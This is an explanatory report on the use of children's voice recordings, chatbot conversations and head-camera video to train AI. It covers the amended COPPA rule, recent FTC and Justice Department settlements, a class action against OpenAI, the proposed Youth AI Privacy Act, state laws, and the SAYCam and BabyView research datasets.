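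The FTC did drop another proposal, which would have covered any "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". That wording might have included the numbers that developers routinely compute from audio before training a speech model. The final rule covers such numbers only if they can identify a person or if the company combines them with an identifier such as the child's name. Developers often store training data alongside an account number, so the rule may still cover many of these numbers.

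#### No indefinite retention

The FTC maintained that the old rule already prohibited companies from keeping children's information indefinitely, and cited its complaints against Amazon, Microsoft and three other companies. The new text explicitly prohibits this. Companies may keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it. They must also publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

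The rule does not set a maximum retention period, so a company can choose its own and defend it as reasonable. It also does not rule out keeping data for training. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether keeping children's information to improve a product would break the rule. The FTC replied that a company can collect information for that purpose if its online notice states the purpose, the business need and the timeframe for deletion.

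The FTC rejected a stricter proposal from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, because it thought the rule's other limits were sufficient. The proposal would have let companies keep a child's information only as long as was necessary and proportionate "to provide the service requested by a child or parent". Under that wording, a company would have struggled to justify keeping Nora's recordings for training, because training a model is not a service that children or parents request from a smart speaker.

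#### Audio that a company deletes at once

A company doesn't need a parent's consent to collect a recording of a child's voice if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately afterwards. It may not collect any other personal information with the recording or disclose the recording to anyone. The FTC has followed this approach since 2017 and has now written it into the COPPA rule. The company must still describe the practice in its online notice.

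The exception is sensible because a child has to speak to a toy to ask it for a story. Training is a different purpose, so a company that keeps the recording for training loses the exception. Alexa would not have qualified either because, according to the complaint, Amazon saved the recordings and linked them to named profiles.

#### Separate consent for disclosure

Before the amendments, companies had to let parents agree to the collection and use of a child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. They must now get separate verifiable consent for disclosure, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC considers a disclosure integral if the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for.

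The FTC mentions artificial intelligence in its commentary on the rule, but not in the rule's text. The commentary covers it because two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to say that training AI is never integral to a service. The FTC agreed, writing that disclosing a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral and requires consent under the new provision. It treats disclosures for advertising or for payment the same way.

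The sentence requires separate parental consent for disclosing a child's information to somebody else. A company that trains its own model on its own recordings makes no such disclosure, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. People sometimes overstate the rule by saying that parents must separately agree to AI training.

### A reading app that trains its own model

Suppose Nora's parents install a reading app for six-year-olds. She reads a page aloud and the app marks the words she gets wrong. COPPA applies because a company runs the app for profit and aims it at children. The company could use the audio exception if the app collected only Nora's voice and deleted each recording as soon as it had marked the page. But the company wants to keep the recordings for a year to train a better speech model for its own app.

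The company first has to notify Nora's parents directly of what it will collect and how it intends to use it, including for training. It then needs their verifiable consent, and one consent can cover both the lessons and the training. Because the company won't disclose Nora's information to anyone, it can use one of the rule's easier methods. For example, it could text her mother to ask for consent and, once she agrees, send a second text to confirm.

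The company must also explain in its published policy why it needs to keep the recordings for a year, and it must delete them when the year ends, or earlier if it no longer needs them. Nora's mother can ask to review the recordings, refuse further use of them or have them deleted at any time. If the company had collected the recordings only for lessons and later decided to train AI on them, it would need new consent, because that would be a material change in how it uses them.

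These duties give a parent useful information but not much choice. The rule doesn't expressly let Nora's mother accept the lessons but refuse the training. If she tells the company to stop using the recordings, the company is generally allowed to end Nora's access to the app. The rule does forbid companies from requiring a child to disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity, and the FTC says a parent's consent can't override this. The app therefore couldn't make Nora read fifty extra sentences just to collect more speech. But it needs her ordinary reading for the lesson, and this provision limits what a company collects, so it is hard to use against later training on the same recordings.

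Common Sense Media, one of the groups that had raised the issue of AI training, also asked the FTC to say that companies should de-identify and aggregate most children's data used for machine learning. The FTC left the provision on necessary information unchanged.

At the end of the year the company deletes the recordings but keeps the model. The rule defines "delete" as removing personal information so that the company no longer maintains it in retrievable form and can't retrieve it in the normal course of business. Employees can't normally play back Nora's reading from a speech recognition model's parameters, so the company can probably keep using the model. This argument would be harder to defend if the model could imitate her voice.

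### A reading app that sends recordings elsewhere

Suppose the company sends the recordings to an outside developer that wants to train a speech model on them and sell it to many customers. The earlier duties still apply, but the company must also tell Nora's parents about the developer. The direct notice must give the developer's name or business category, and the purpose of the disclosure. The online notice must give both the name and the category.

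The company then needs the separate consent. It can ask during sign-up, as long as Nora's mother agrees to the disclosure through a distinct action, such as ticking another box. The FTC warns that consent will not count if the design misleads or pressures parents. If Nora's mother refuses, the company can't shut Nora out of the app for that reason.

If the company sends out the recordings, it also can't use the text-message method, because the rule reserves that method for companies that don't disclose children's information. It would need a stronger check, such as a card transaction. It must also take reasonable steps to determine that the developer can keep the recordings secure, and get the developer's written assurance that it will.

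These requirements would still apply if the company removed Nora's name from the files, because a recording of her voice is itself personal information. A transcript with nothing to identify her probably isn't personal information, so the company could share it more freely.

If the developer only transcribes Nora's reading so that the app can mark it, the disclosure is integral to the service and does not need separate consent. The company does need separate consent for the developer to also keep the file to train its general model.

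A contractor that trains a model only for the reading app is harder to classify. The rule doesn't count a business as a third party if it supports a service's internal operations and uses the information for nothing else. Its list of internal operations includes maintaining the service and personalising content, but not training a model. The company could argue that training is part of maintaining the app, but that argument is weak, and a cautious company would ask for the separate consent.

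The COPPA rule makes it easier for a company to train on children's recordings if it builds its own models. A small reading app that needs an outside developer has to obtain separate parental consent, and must let a child keep using the app if the parent refuses. A large technology company that runs both the children's service and the AI research needs only the general consent, even if it trains on recordings of far more children. The FTC says that separate consent is necessary when a disclosure isn't integral to the service and goes to any entity other than the one providing it, so companies with the same owner can't share recordings freely on that basis alone.

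One reasonable argument for treating disclosure more strictly is that every transfer creates another copy, held by a business the parent did not choose and may never have heard of. Parents can also more easily send a deletion request to the company whose app their child uses. But parents who object to AI training may care as much about their child's voice being used as about which company trains the model, and the amended rule gives them a separate choice only about disclosure.

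### Enforcement since the amendments

Two large COPPA settlements since the amendments concerned advertising and accounts, not AI training. National Law Review's *Court Approves Disney’s $10 Million FTC Settlement Resolving COPPA Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved the first in December 2025. The government's complaint alleged that Disney failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which let YouTube collect data from viewers under 13 that was then used for targeted advertising. Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to comply with the rule.

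The other case was against TikTok, which the government sued in 2024. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026), the government's main allegations were that TikTok had let millions of children under 13 open accounts without their parents' knowledge or consent, and had made it difficult for parents to get the accounts deleted. The Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement on 21 August 2026, 16 times Amazon's penalty. TikTok would pay $300 million at once and the remaining $100 million when a court cancelled a 2019 order against Musical.ly, the app's predecessor.

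The government would have obtained little besides money. MLex (2026) reported that the settlement imposed no requirements on TikTok's future conduct, whereas under the 2019 order the company could be held in contempt of court if it broke COPPA again. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said TikTok had "bought its way out of protecting children's privacy". In its announcement, the Justice Department responded to such concerns by pointing to changes TikTok had already made, including better age controls and parental oversight.

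MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that a federal judge rejected the FTC's settlement with TikTok on 21 September. For a child whose data TikTok holds, the rules on what TikTok could do would have mattered more than the payment. Amazon paid much less, but its order required it to delete inactive profiles and restricted its use of deleted recordings. The TikTok settlement had no comparable terms.

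Meta was also on trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 over alleged violations of COPPA and several state laws, according to Ortutay's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy*.

The government brought the Disney and TikTok cases before the April 2026 compliance date, so neither tests the new provisions on separate consent and written retention policies. Companies deciding whether they can train on children's recordings still have to rely mainly on the rule's wording, the FTC's commentary and the Alexa settlement.

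### Teenagers and schools

The amendments did not raise COPPA's age limit. Once Nora turns 13, COPPA no longer requires a company to ask her parents before it records her voice, makes a voiceprint from it or trains a model on new recordings. Proposed US rules would protect people under 18, but they are not yet law.

The FTC Act has no age limit, so it gives teenagers some protection. If a company promises a 15-year-old that it will delete her recordings and then keeps them for training, the FTC can accuse it of deception, as it accused Amazon over adult Alexa users. The restriction on Amazon's use of deleted voice recordings also covers people of all ages. But the FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that doesn't promise to delete recordings and explains in its privacy policy that it trains on them.

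The rules for schools are also unfinished. In 2024 the FTC proposed an exception letting schools authorise the collection of pupils' information in place of parents, and defining what counted as an educational purpose. It did not adopt the exception because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on pupils' records, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. For now the FTC enforces COPPA in schools under its existing guidance, which lets a school consent for parents only when the company uses the information for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose.

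So if Nora's teacher signs up the whole class for the reading app, the school's consent can cover using the recordings for lessons, but not sending them to a developer that sells speech models. Training a model to improve the app itself is less clear, because the school would get a better app and the company a more valuable product. The abandoned definitions might have settled this. Until the FTC returns to the question, a company that wants to train on classroom recordings would be safer asking the parents for consent.

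## Children's conversations with chatbots

COPPA does not protect 15-year-olds, who may well tell a chatbot things that they tell nobody else. About two-thirds of teenagers reported using AI chatbots in 2025, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to the findings in the *Youth AI Privacy Act*. This U.S. Senate bill would ban companies from training AI on what those teenagers type, which few American laws now prevent. In October 2026 a mother asked a federal court to rule that children can't agree to the terms that OpenAI relies on.

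### What a chatbot keeps

Suppose Nora photographs her algebra worksheet, which has her name and school at the top, and asks a chatbot why her answer is wrong. She gives the explanation a thumbs-up. A week later, at one in the morning, she dictates a message about a friend called Maya who has stopped speaking to her, and mentions that she has been skipping lunch. The company that runs the chatbot now has the text of both conversations, the photograph, her rating and the time of each message. It may also have a recording of her voice.

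King, Klyman and colleagues point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that a chat can reveal more than a form or a search query because people explain themselves. A form might record that a child skips meals, while a chat can also record why, when it started and who else is involved.

OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Canada's privacy regulators examined this fine-tuning on users' chats.

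In one common method, a trainer writes or chooses a good reply to a message like Nora's, and the company adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. Ratings affect the chatbot less directly. The company uses many ratings to train a second model that predicts which replies people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well on the second model.

Chatbots are usually trained to produce the reply, not the user's message, so the chatbot is less likely to memorise Nora's words than the text of a web page used in pre-training. But a sympathetic reply might well mention Maya and the skipped lunches. Unless the company masks those details, the chatbot learns to write them too.

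People may read the chats too. King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI both describe having people review chats for training, and that Google warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A 15-year-old is unlikely to have read that warning.

### Six developers' policies in 2025

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening accounts to see which notices a new user would see. They sorted the contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

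All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it announced a change in August 2025. The companies generally did not train on business customers' data unless those customers opted in, so businesses had better protection than teenagers who used the chatbots.

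The policies differed more on users under 18.

| Company | Accounts for teenagers | Training on teenagers' chats, as King and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not allowed under 18, but no age check at sign-up | Policy is to collect no data from under-18s |
| Microsoft | Allowed | Signed-in users under 18 excluded |
| Google | Allowed | Only if the teenager opts in |
| Meta | Allowed from 13 | Not stated, but likely by default |
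| OpenAI | Allowed from 13 | Not stated, but likely by default |
| Amazon | Findings conflict | Not stated, but likely by default |

King and colleagues conclude that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. The four are Google, which asked teenagers for permission first, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, whose practice the researchers inferred because the companies did not state it. The inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI, which allow teenage users and described no separate treatment for them. It is weaker for Amazon, because the researchers say in their text that the company allows accounts from the age of 13 but say in their summary table that it does not.

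Whether children can legally consent to training depends on their age and the law, so the researchers' claim that they cannot is too broad. A 15-year-old can consent to some uses of her data in several European countries.

### OpenAI's settings for teenagers

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can manage about a dozen settings. One of these, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on by default.

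If Nora's mother turns it off, Nora can't turn it back on while the accounts are linked. Nora can unlink them whenever she likes, though her mother will get a notification. If they never link accounts, Nora has to find the opt-out herself.

The setting's name could also easily lead a parent going down the list to think it concerns product quality. King and colleagues criticised the same wording in the adult version for presenting the company's interest as a public good, which makes refusing seem selfish.

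OpenAI treats recordings more cautiously. According to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation FAQ*, the company may train on dictated audio only if the user has chosen to share it. If Nora deletes a chat, OpenAI normally deletes the audio clip within 30 days. But it can keep the clip if she had already shared it for training and OpenAI has disconnected it from her account.

The company also knows or estimates which of its users are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August that users get a version with extra protections if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software classifies them as under 18. These protections include a reminder about sensitive details before some image uploads, which might lead Nora to crop her name off the worksheet. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds the company does not currently show teenagers advertisements.

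A company that can keep advertisements away from these accounts could also exclude the accounts from fine-tuning, as Microsoft said it did in 2025. OpenAI argues that training on real conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. This argument has some force for teenagers, because a model fine-tuned only on adults' conversations might miss the way a 14-year-old hints at self-harm, much as speech software trained on adults misrecognises children's speech. That is a reason to use some teenagers' chats for a specific purpose, preferably after asking, but a weak reason to take all of them by default, including chats about algebra.

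### The class action of October 2026

A mother from Hawaii, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 13 October 2026. No court has ruled on her allegations.

A Hawaii mother is suing OpenAI on behalf of her two children. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) relays the San Francisco Chronicle's account of what they allegedly shared with ChatGPT. The 12-year-old daughter started in February with questions about dinner and homework. She later sent selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her 16-year-old brother used ChatGPT for schoolwork and relationship advice, and uploaded pictures of himself and his surroundings.

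Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of building ChatGPT to draw personal information out of children, assembling a profile of each child and training its models on the data. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for users under 18 and bar children under 13. But the plaintiffs say that a child need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue", and that OpenAI never contacts the parents.

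COPPA would do little for this family. The son is too old for it. According to the plaintiffs' account of sign-up, the daughter would have had to claim to be at least 13, so OpenAI could deny knowing her real age. COPPA also does not let parents sue. The plaintiffs therefore rely on California's rules about contracts with minors.

They cite section 1568.5 of the Civil Code, under which a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as the parent's consent. They also cite section 6701 of the Family Code, which bars minors from delegating a power or making a contract about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control.

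In California, a minor's contract is ordinarily valid until the minor cancels it. A contract that falls under the second provision, section 6701, is void from the start, so the child would not have to cancel it. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's arbitration clause, which would otherwise keep many of these disputes out of court, would be void too. They also argue that the age a child typed at sign-up makes no difference.

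This will be hard to establish. Nora's messages are firmly in her control until she sends them, and delegating a power usually means letting someone act on your behalf. In C.M.D. v. Facebook (2014), a federal court in the same district rejected similar arguments about Facebook's use of minors' names and pictures in advertising. The plaintiffs acknowledge that nobody has yet asked California's courts to apply these laws to an AI company.

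The argument about parental consent looks stronger. If a child's click can't count as a parent's consent, OpenAI may have no evidence that most of these parents consented. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI needed the parents' consent and that it profited unjustly by going ahead without it.

The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and has given ChatGPT at least one token of data since November 2022. The plaintiffs want a ruling that the terms are void, repayment of OpenAI's gains, punitive damages, and a share of the company or its cash value in proportion to the tokens each child supplied. They compare OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and owes the grapes' owner the value of the wine.

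The result of the comparison depends almost entirely on which formula a court picks. The plaintiffs put OpenAI's value at over $1 trillion. If a court divided $1 trillion equally among 10 trillion training tokens, for example, each token would be worth 10 cents, and a teenager who had typed 100,000 of them would get $10,000. This calculation ignores the contribution of the engineers and computers, and it gives a token from a complaint about homework the same value as one from a physics textbook. A court willing to award anything would probably look for a lower figure.

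OpenAI had not filed an answer when Bot Mutiny reported on the complaint the next day. By then eight states had also sued the company, each in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a second allegation, that the company collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to identify which users were children. OpenAI's public replies concern the states' cases and don't address whether a teenager's click is enough to permit training. A spokesperson said the company disagreed with the allegations and pointed to ChatGPT for Teens. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's comment that no system is perfect. OpenAI has also argued that such lawsuits could push teenagers towards services with fewer protections.

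### The Youth AI Privacy Act

The Senate bill would make that question irrelevant for training, because nobody could give permission. Senator Edward Markey introduced it as S. 4199 in March 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved it unanimously on 5 August. To become law, it must still pass the full Senate and the House of Representatives, and the president would normally have to sign it. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

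Markey's substitute text for the committee replaces the entire original bill. It would bar a "deployer", meaning anyone who owns or operates a chatbot or makes it available to users, from training an algorithm on the personal data of users the deployer knows are under 18, or from passing that data to someone else for training.

A separate, broader provision covers all "input data", which means anything a user gives the chatbot, including text, pictures, audio and files. A company could use a known minor's input only to respond to that minor, to test for risks of harm to users, or to address such risks. If the bill protected only personal data, a company could remove Nora's name from her chats, argue that they no longer identified anyone, and train on the rest.

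The bill's ban on training has no exception for parental consent. Nora's mother could let the chatbot use Nora's earlier messages for up to 30 days when answering Nora, instead of the default maximum of three days, but she could not consent to training on them. In this respect the bill is much stricter than COPPA, under which a parent can allow a company to train on a six-year-old's voice.

#### The safety exceptions

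A company could still process a minor's data to find or address risks of harm. If OpenAI noticed ChatGPT giving diet tips to teenagers who showed signs of an eating disorder, it could study those chats. On the most natural reading, it could also fine-tune the model on some of them, probably including Nora's message about skipping lunch, to improve its responses.

Without these exceptions, the bill might make chatbots more dangerous for the people it is meant to protect. But the text doesn't define harm, and the users at risk don't have to be minors. A company could try to argue that wrong answers to algebra questions harm pupils, and that training on everybody's homework addresses the problem. The requirement that safety be the "express purpose" gives a regulator some basis to object. The exceptions also contain no rule about masking names or how long a company may keep the chats.

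#### When a company "knows"

The bill would apply when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, or when knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The FTC or a state attorney general would have to decide from all the evidence whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known.

This is broader than COPPA's test for general-audience services, which requires actual knowledge. If Nora gives her real birth date, the company has actual knowledge of her age. If she claims to be 19 but writes every evening about ninth-grade algebra and asks how to get round her mother's bedtime rule, a regulator would have a decent case. If she only uses the chatbot twice, to convert cups into grams, the regulator would have no case. OpenAI's age estimates would count heavily against the company if it trained on the chats of someone its software had classed as a teenager.

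#### A chat and a photograph

Suppose Nora's football club has a picture of her on its public website. She uploads the same picture to a chatbot and asks whether her hair looks better short.

When a child uploads a picture to a chatbot, the uploaded copy is input data. If the company knows she is a minor, it can't train an image model on that copy, even if anybody could find the picture online.

If the company's crawler copies the picture from the club's website, the ban generally doesn't apply, because the bill excludes most publicly available information from personal data. Publicly available information includes material on any website open to everyone, even if the site charges a fee or requires a login. The exclusion doesn't cover information that someone has restricted to a specific audience, so it wouldn't cover a picture of Nora on her own private account. The training ban concerns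 only the chatbot's users, so it wouldn't protect Nora if she had never used the company's chatbot.

The same division could affect a chat that Nora shares. King and colleagues note that OpenAI let search engines index users' shared chats until a public backlash, and that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for indexing. A rival company that scraped such a page could treat it as publicly available, while the company that ran the original conversation could not train on it because it would still be Nora's input.

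The exclusion doesn't cover biometric information, which counts as personal data even if it is public. The bill doesn't define biometric information, so it is unclear whether the club's photograph falls under the ban because it shows Nora's face. A court might decide that it doesn't, following the GDPR, Illinois's biometric law and the COPPA rule, which all distinguish an ordinary photograph from a face template.

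On that reading, the ban does not cover the crawler's copy until someone computes a template from it. A company then could not train on the template if it knew the template belonged to a minor who used its chatbot. If a court held that any picture of a face was biometric information, the exception would cover a large share of the photographs on the web. Congress seems unlikely to have done that without saying so, and defining the term would remove the doubt.

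#### Who could enforce it

The FTC could enforce the ban as it does its own rules on unfair and deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue for injunctions and damages, but not over a violation that the FTC was already pursuing against the same company.

Parents and guardians could sue too. A court could award them actual and punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and could order the company to stop. If the bill had been law, the mother in Hawaii could have sued under it over any later training on her son's chats without arguing about what a minor can delegate. She would still have needed to show that OpenAI knew or should have known his age. Teenagers could not bring a claim themselves, which is awkward for a 17-year-old who has told a chatbot something she doesn't want her parents to know.

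The text has no provision about models that companies have already trained on minors' chats. It would let states keep or pass any rule at least as protective as the federal one.

### Would companies have to check everyone's age?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group, Daly (2026) argues in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that the bill would require more data collection and make lawful speech harder to access. Daly thinks the problem is that the bill protects only certain users. A service that owes special duties to minors has to check every user's age to identify them. Adults would therefore have to hand over a birth date, a face scan or an identity document, and a database of such records is an attractive target for thieves.

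Daly published this two days before the committee vote and linked to the bill as Markey had introduced it. Supporters of the substitute can answer that it expressly does not require companies to install age verification or to collect any information about age beyond what they already gather in the normal course of business.

That explains well what the law would demand, but it is less convincing about what companies would do. A company that could face punitive damages for missing what a reasonable person would have noticed has a motive to check users' ages, whatever the bill requires. OpenAI already estimates users' ages without such a law, and adults whom it wrongly places in the teenage version can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

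The objection is weaker for training than for the rest of the bill. If a company wrongly treats a 30-year-old as a minor, the bill's limits on memory and notifications will annoy her, and she may have to show identification to lift them. But she will never notice if the company leaves her chats out of fine-tuning, and the company loses almost nothing by doing so. It could therefore exclude every account it was unsure about without asking for identification. It would still have to estimate ages, which involves some analysis of what people do and write.

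A rule that protected everyone would avoid much of the problem. King and colleagues recommend that companies train on users' chats only if those users opt in, whatever their age, and that they never enrol children by default. A company that did this would need to know the ages only of users who opted in. It would also get far fewer chats to train on, which is presumably why all six companies made training the default.

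### Talking toys

An AI toy is in some ways an easier case. Suppose that at six, Nora had a talking bear that ran on a chatbot. The maker could hardly claim not to know its users were children, so COPPA would apply in full, as it does to children's smart speakers.

The Senate bill would also cover the talking bear, because it defines chatbots to include those that respond by audio and simulate interpersonal interaction. The maker could not train on what Nora said to the bear, even with her mother's consent. If Nora told the bear on Monday that she loved stegosaurs, it could not use that fact the following Monday unless her mother had chosen a longer memory.

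Many small companies that sell AI products rent the language model from a larger developer, which may leave a gap in the bill. The training ban applies to deployers. A toy maker is clearly a deployer, so it could not send Nora's recordings to the developer for training, but it would have to send her words so that the model could answer her. If the developer kept those words and later trained on them for its own purposes, it could argue that it had only supplied the model for the bear and had never made a chatbot available to Nora.

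A regulator might reply that whoever runs the model also operates the chatbot. The bill says that a company can be both a developer and a deployer, which supports this argument but doesn't settle it. A simple fix would be to extend the training ban to developers, whom the bill's advertising ban already covers.

COPPA partly closes this gap for young children, because the toy maker, like the reading app, would need a parent's separate consent before disclosing recordings to train the developer's own model. A parent choosing a toy should therefore check which company supplies the model and what that company may keep, as well as the toy maker's policy.

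### Rules already in force

California has a law that lets minors remove things they have posted online, and King and colleagues suggest that keeping children's chats in training sets could violate it. This seems doubtful for most chats, because the law defines posted material as something another user can access, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't. The law might apply to a chat that a child had shared by a public link.

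The state's newer law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and must take steps against sexually explicit material, but the law has no rule on training. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, he also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots.

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, is much closer to the Senate bill. It protects users under 18 when the company actually knows their age or runs a service aimed mainly at minors. The company may process the personal data of users aged 13 to 17 only with their informed consent or when strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the law. Those purposes include providing the service the teenager asked for and running the company's internal operations, but the law expressly excludes research and development from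 internal operations.

Fine-tuning a future model looks like research and development. If so, a company that knows Nora is 15 and lives in New York has to ask her first. It must make the request separately from any other, tell her that she can refuse and keep using the service, and make refusal the most prominent option. A training setting that is already on when she opens her account would not meet these requirements. A company might argue that improving the chatbot is part of providing it, but that seems to conflict with the exclusion of research and development. It might also argue that chats without names are no longer personal data, but that depends on how thoroughly it has removed details like Maya's name and the school on the worksheet.

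The main difference from the Senate bill is that New York lets teenagers consent to the use of their data. This respects the choice of a 16-year-old who wants to help improve a tool she uses every day, but it also lets a company keep trying to persuade her. For children under 13, New York follows COPPA, which leaves the decision to a parent.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent before a company processes it. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft measures for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, that would generally require providers to get separate consent from users before training on their conversations. The draft applied to adults as well as children, so a company could not have avoided this requirement by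 claiming that it didn't know a user's age.

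## A toddler's head-camera recordings: consenting for a child

In most of the cases so far, developers trained on children's data without asking anyone, or relied on terms that few parents had read. The three families in a research project called SAYCam agreed beforehand and put the cameras on their children themselves. All three mothers were psychologists, so they probably understood research better than most parents. If a parent's permission can ever justify training a model on recordings of a child's life, it should here.

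### One child's recordings and the model

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from three children, two in the United States and one in Australia. Each child wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and finishing at 24 to 31 months. The cameras ran at home, in the car, around the neighbourhood and in workplaces where the child spent time. The recordings total roughly 500 hours of video, 221 of them from a boy researchers call child S.

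Coders tagged part of the footage by place, activity and object so that other researchers could search it. The activities include crying, nursing and getting dressed. Sullivan and colleagues note that someone studying what babies hear while nursing, for example, would find 53 videos.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of child S's footage, recorded when he was 6 to 25 months old. They wanted to know whether a learner with no built-in knowledge of language could start to connect words with things from only what one child saw and heard. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* dates the filming to 2013 and 2014, so child S was about 11 when the paper came out and is about 14 now.

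The researchers paired 600,000 still frames from the video with 37,500 transcribed utterances, a far smaller dataset than the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, the model LAION used to match pictures with captions. Like CLIP, the researchers' model turned frames and words into lists of numbers. Training moved the lists for a frame and an utterance from the same moment closer together, and moved the lists for mismatched pairs apart.

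To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from child S's recordings. It picked the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the training pairs so that the words no longer matched the pictures, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the model had learned from what child S saw while people were talking. The original model scored only 34.7 per cent on photographs of objects on white backgrounds.

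Some of what the model learned was particular to child S. It confused "hand" with sand, because people around him mostly talked about hands when he was playing in sand. Its examples of "stairs" fell into two groups, one of wooden stairs indoors and one of a blue set outside. These details are harmless, but they come from one boy's home and habits, and a model trained on millions of families would mix them with details from other homes.

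Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. They trained separate models on each child's recordings, and all the models learned some words. The models trained on child A's recordings did worst, perhaps because her parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see.

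### What the parents agreed to

Anyone can download the model that Vong and colleagues trained, but the footage is held in Databrary, a research video library at New York University. Databrary admits only investigators whose institutions have signed an agreement, and people working under them. They must keep the recordings confidential and may not use them commercially.

Even so, the audience is large. More than 780 institutions have approved the agreement, according to Databrary's *Ethical Data Sharing*. One agreement covers every shared dataset, and Databrary says an authorised investigator may use the recordings for many purposes that their institution approves, without going back to the family each time.

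Ethics boards at Stanford University and Skidmore College approved SAYCam. Everyone whose face appears in the videos gave at least spoken agreement, and the researchers left out recordings of people who might be identifiable if they couldn't get their agreement. Sullivan and colleagues do not reproduce the forms the parents signed. Databrary's *Data Sharing Release* (2020), a template that researchers may adapt, shows what such a form can look like, though it is several years newer than child S's recordings.

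The template separates the decision to take part in a study from the decision to share the recordings. It includes a warning that faces, voices and spoken names may identify a family. Databrary never deletes a file once someone has uploaded it. Parents can later revoke their permission to share the recordings, which prevents new researchers from getting them, but nobody can retrieve what other researchers already have.

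The template tells parents that sharing will speed up research on human development and behaviour. It does not mention training AI.

### BabyView's newer terms

A larger project, BabyView, was planned with these problems in mind. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes 868 hours of recordings from 31 families, most of them in California, with children between five months and just over three years old. The total is still growing, with 1,428 hours in the second release and a goal of 4,000 (BabyView Project, *Dataset*).

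The researchers obtained consent in one-to-one conversations. Parents chose when to record, could mark a video for deletion, and had six months after each recording to withdraw any part of it. Long and colleagues planned to release nothing until that period had ended for every video. This is an improvement because parents can withdraw a recording during the six months before any outside researcher has a copy. Databrary's agreement bars anyone given access from re-identifying the families or passing the videos on.

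The families were also paid for each minute they recorded, plus bonuses for filling in questionnaires. The total was $18,370, or about $21 per hour of video. That seems too little to tempt many of these families, whose average income was over $230,000.

But the six months run from the date of recording, so they end before even the oldest children turn four. The safeguard gives Nora's parents time to change their minds, though it expires while Nora is still too young to use it herself.

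In May 2026 researchers led by Meta put the recordings to a new use, a public competition in which entrants train a model only on 863 hours of BabyView video (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026, *EgoBabyVLM*). The researchers' own models scored at most 53.6 per cent on a test of word and grammar understanding where chance is 50. They hope the competition will produce methods that learn from messy real-life video, which they say would help in wearable devices and robotics.

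There is no sign that this broke Databrary's rules. A published benchmark is research, and co-author Michael Frank of Stanford helped create both SAYCam and BabyView. Still, a company that develops a method on toddlers' recordings can later put the method into a product without using the recordings again, and a ban on commercial use of the data doesn't prevent that. Some parents would be pleased to have helped, and others might feel that they had agreed only to research in developmental psychology.

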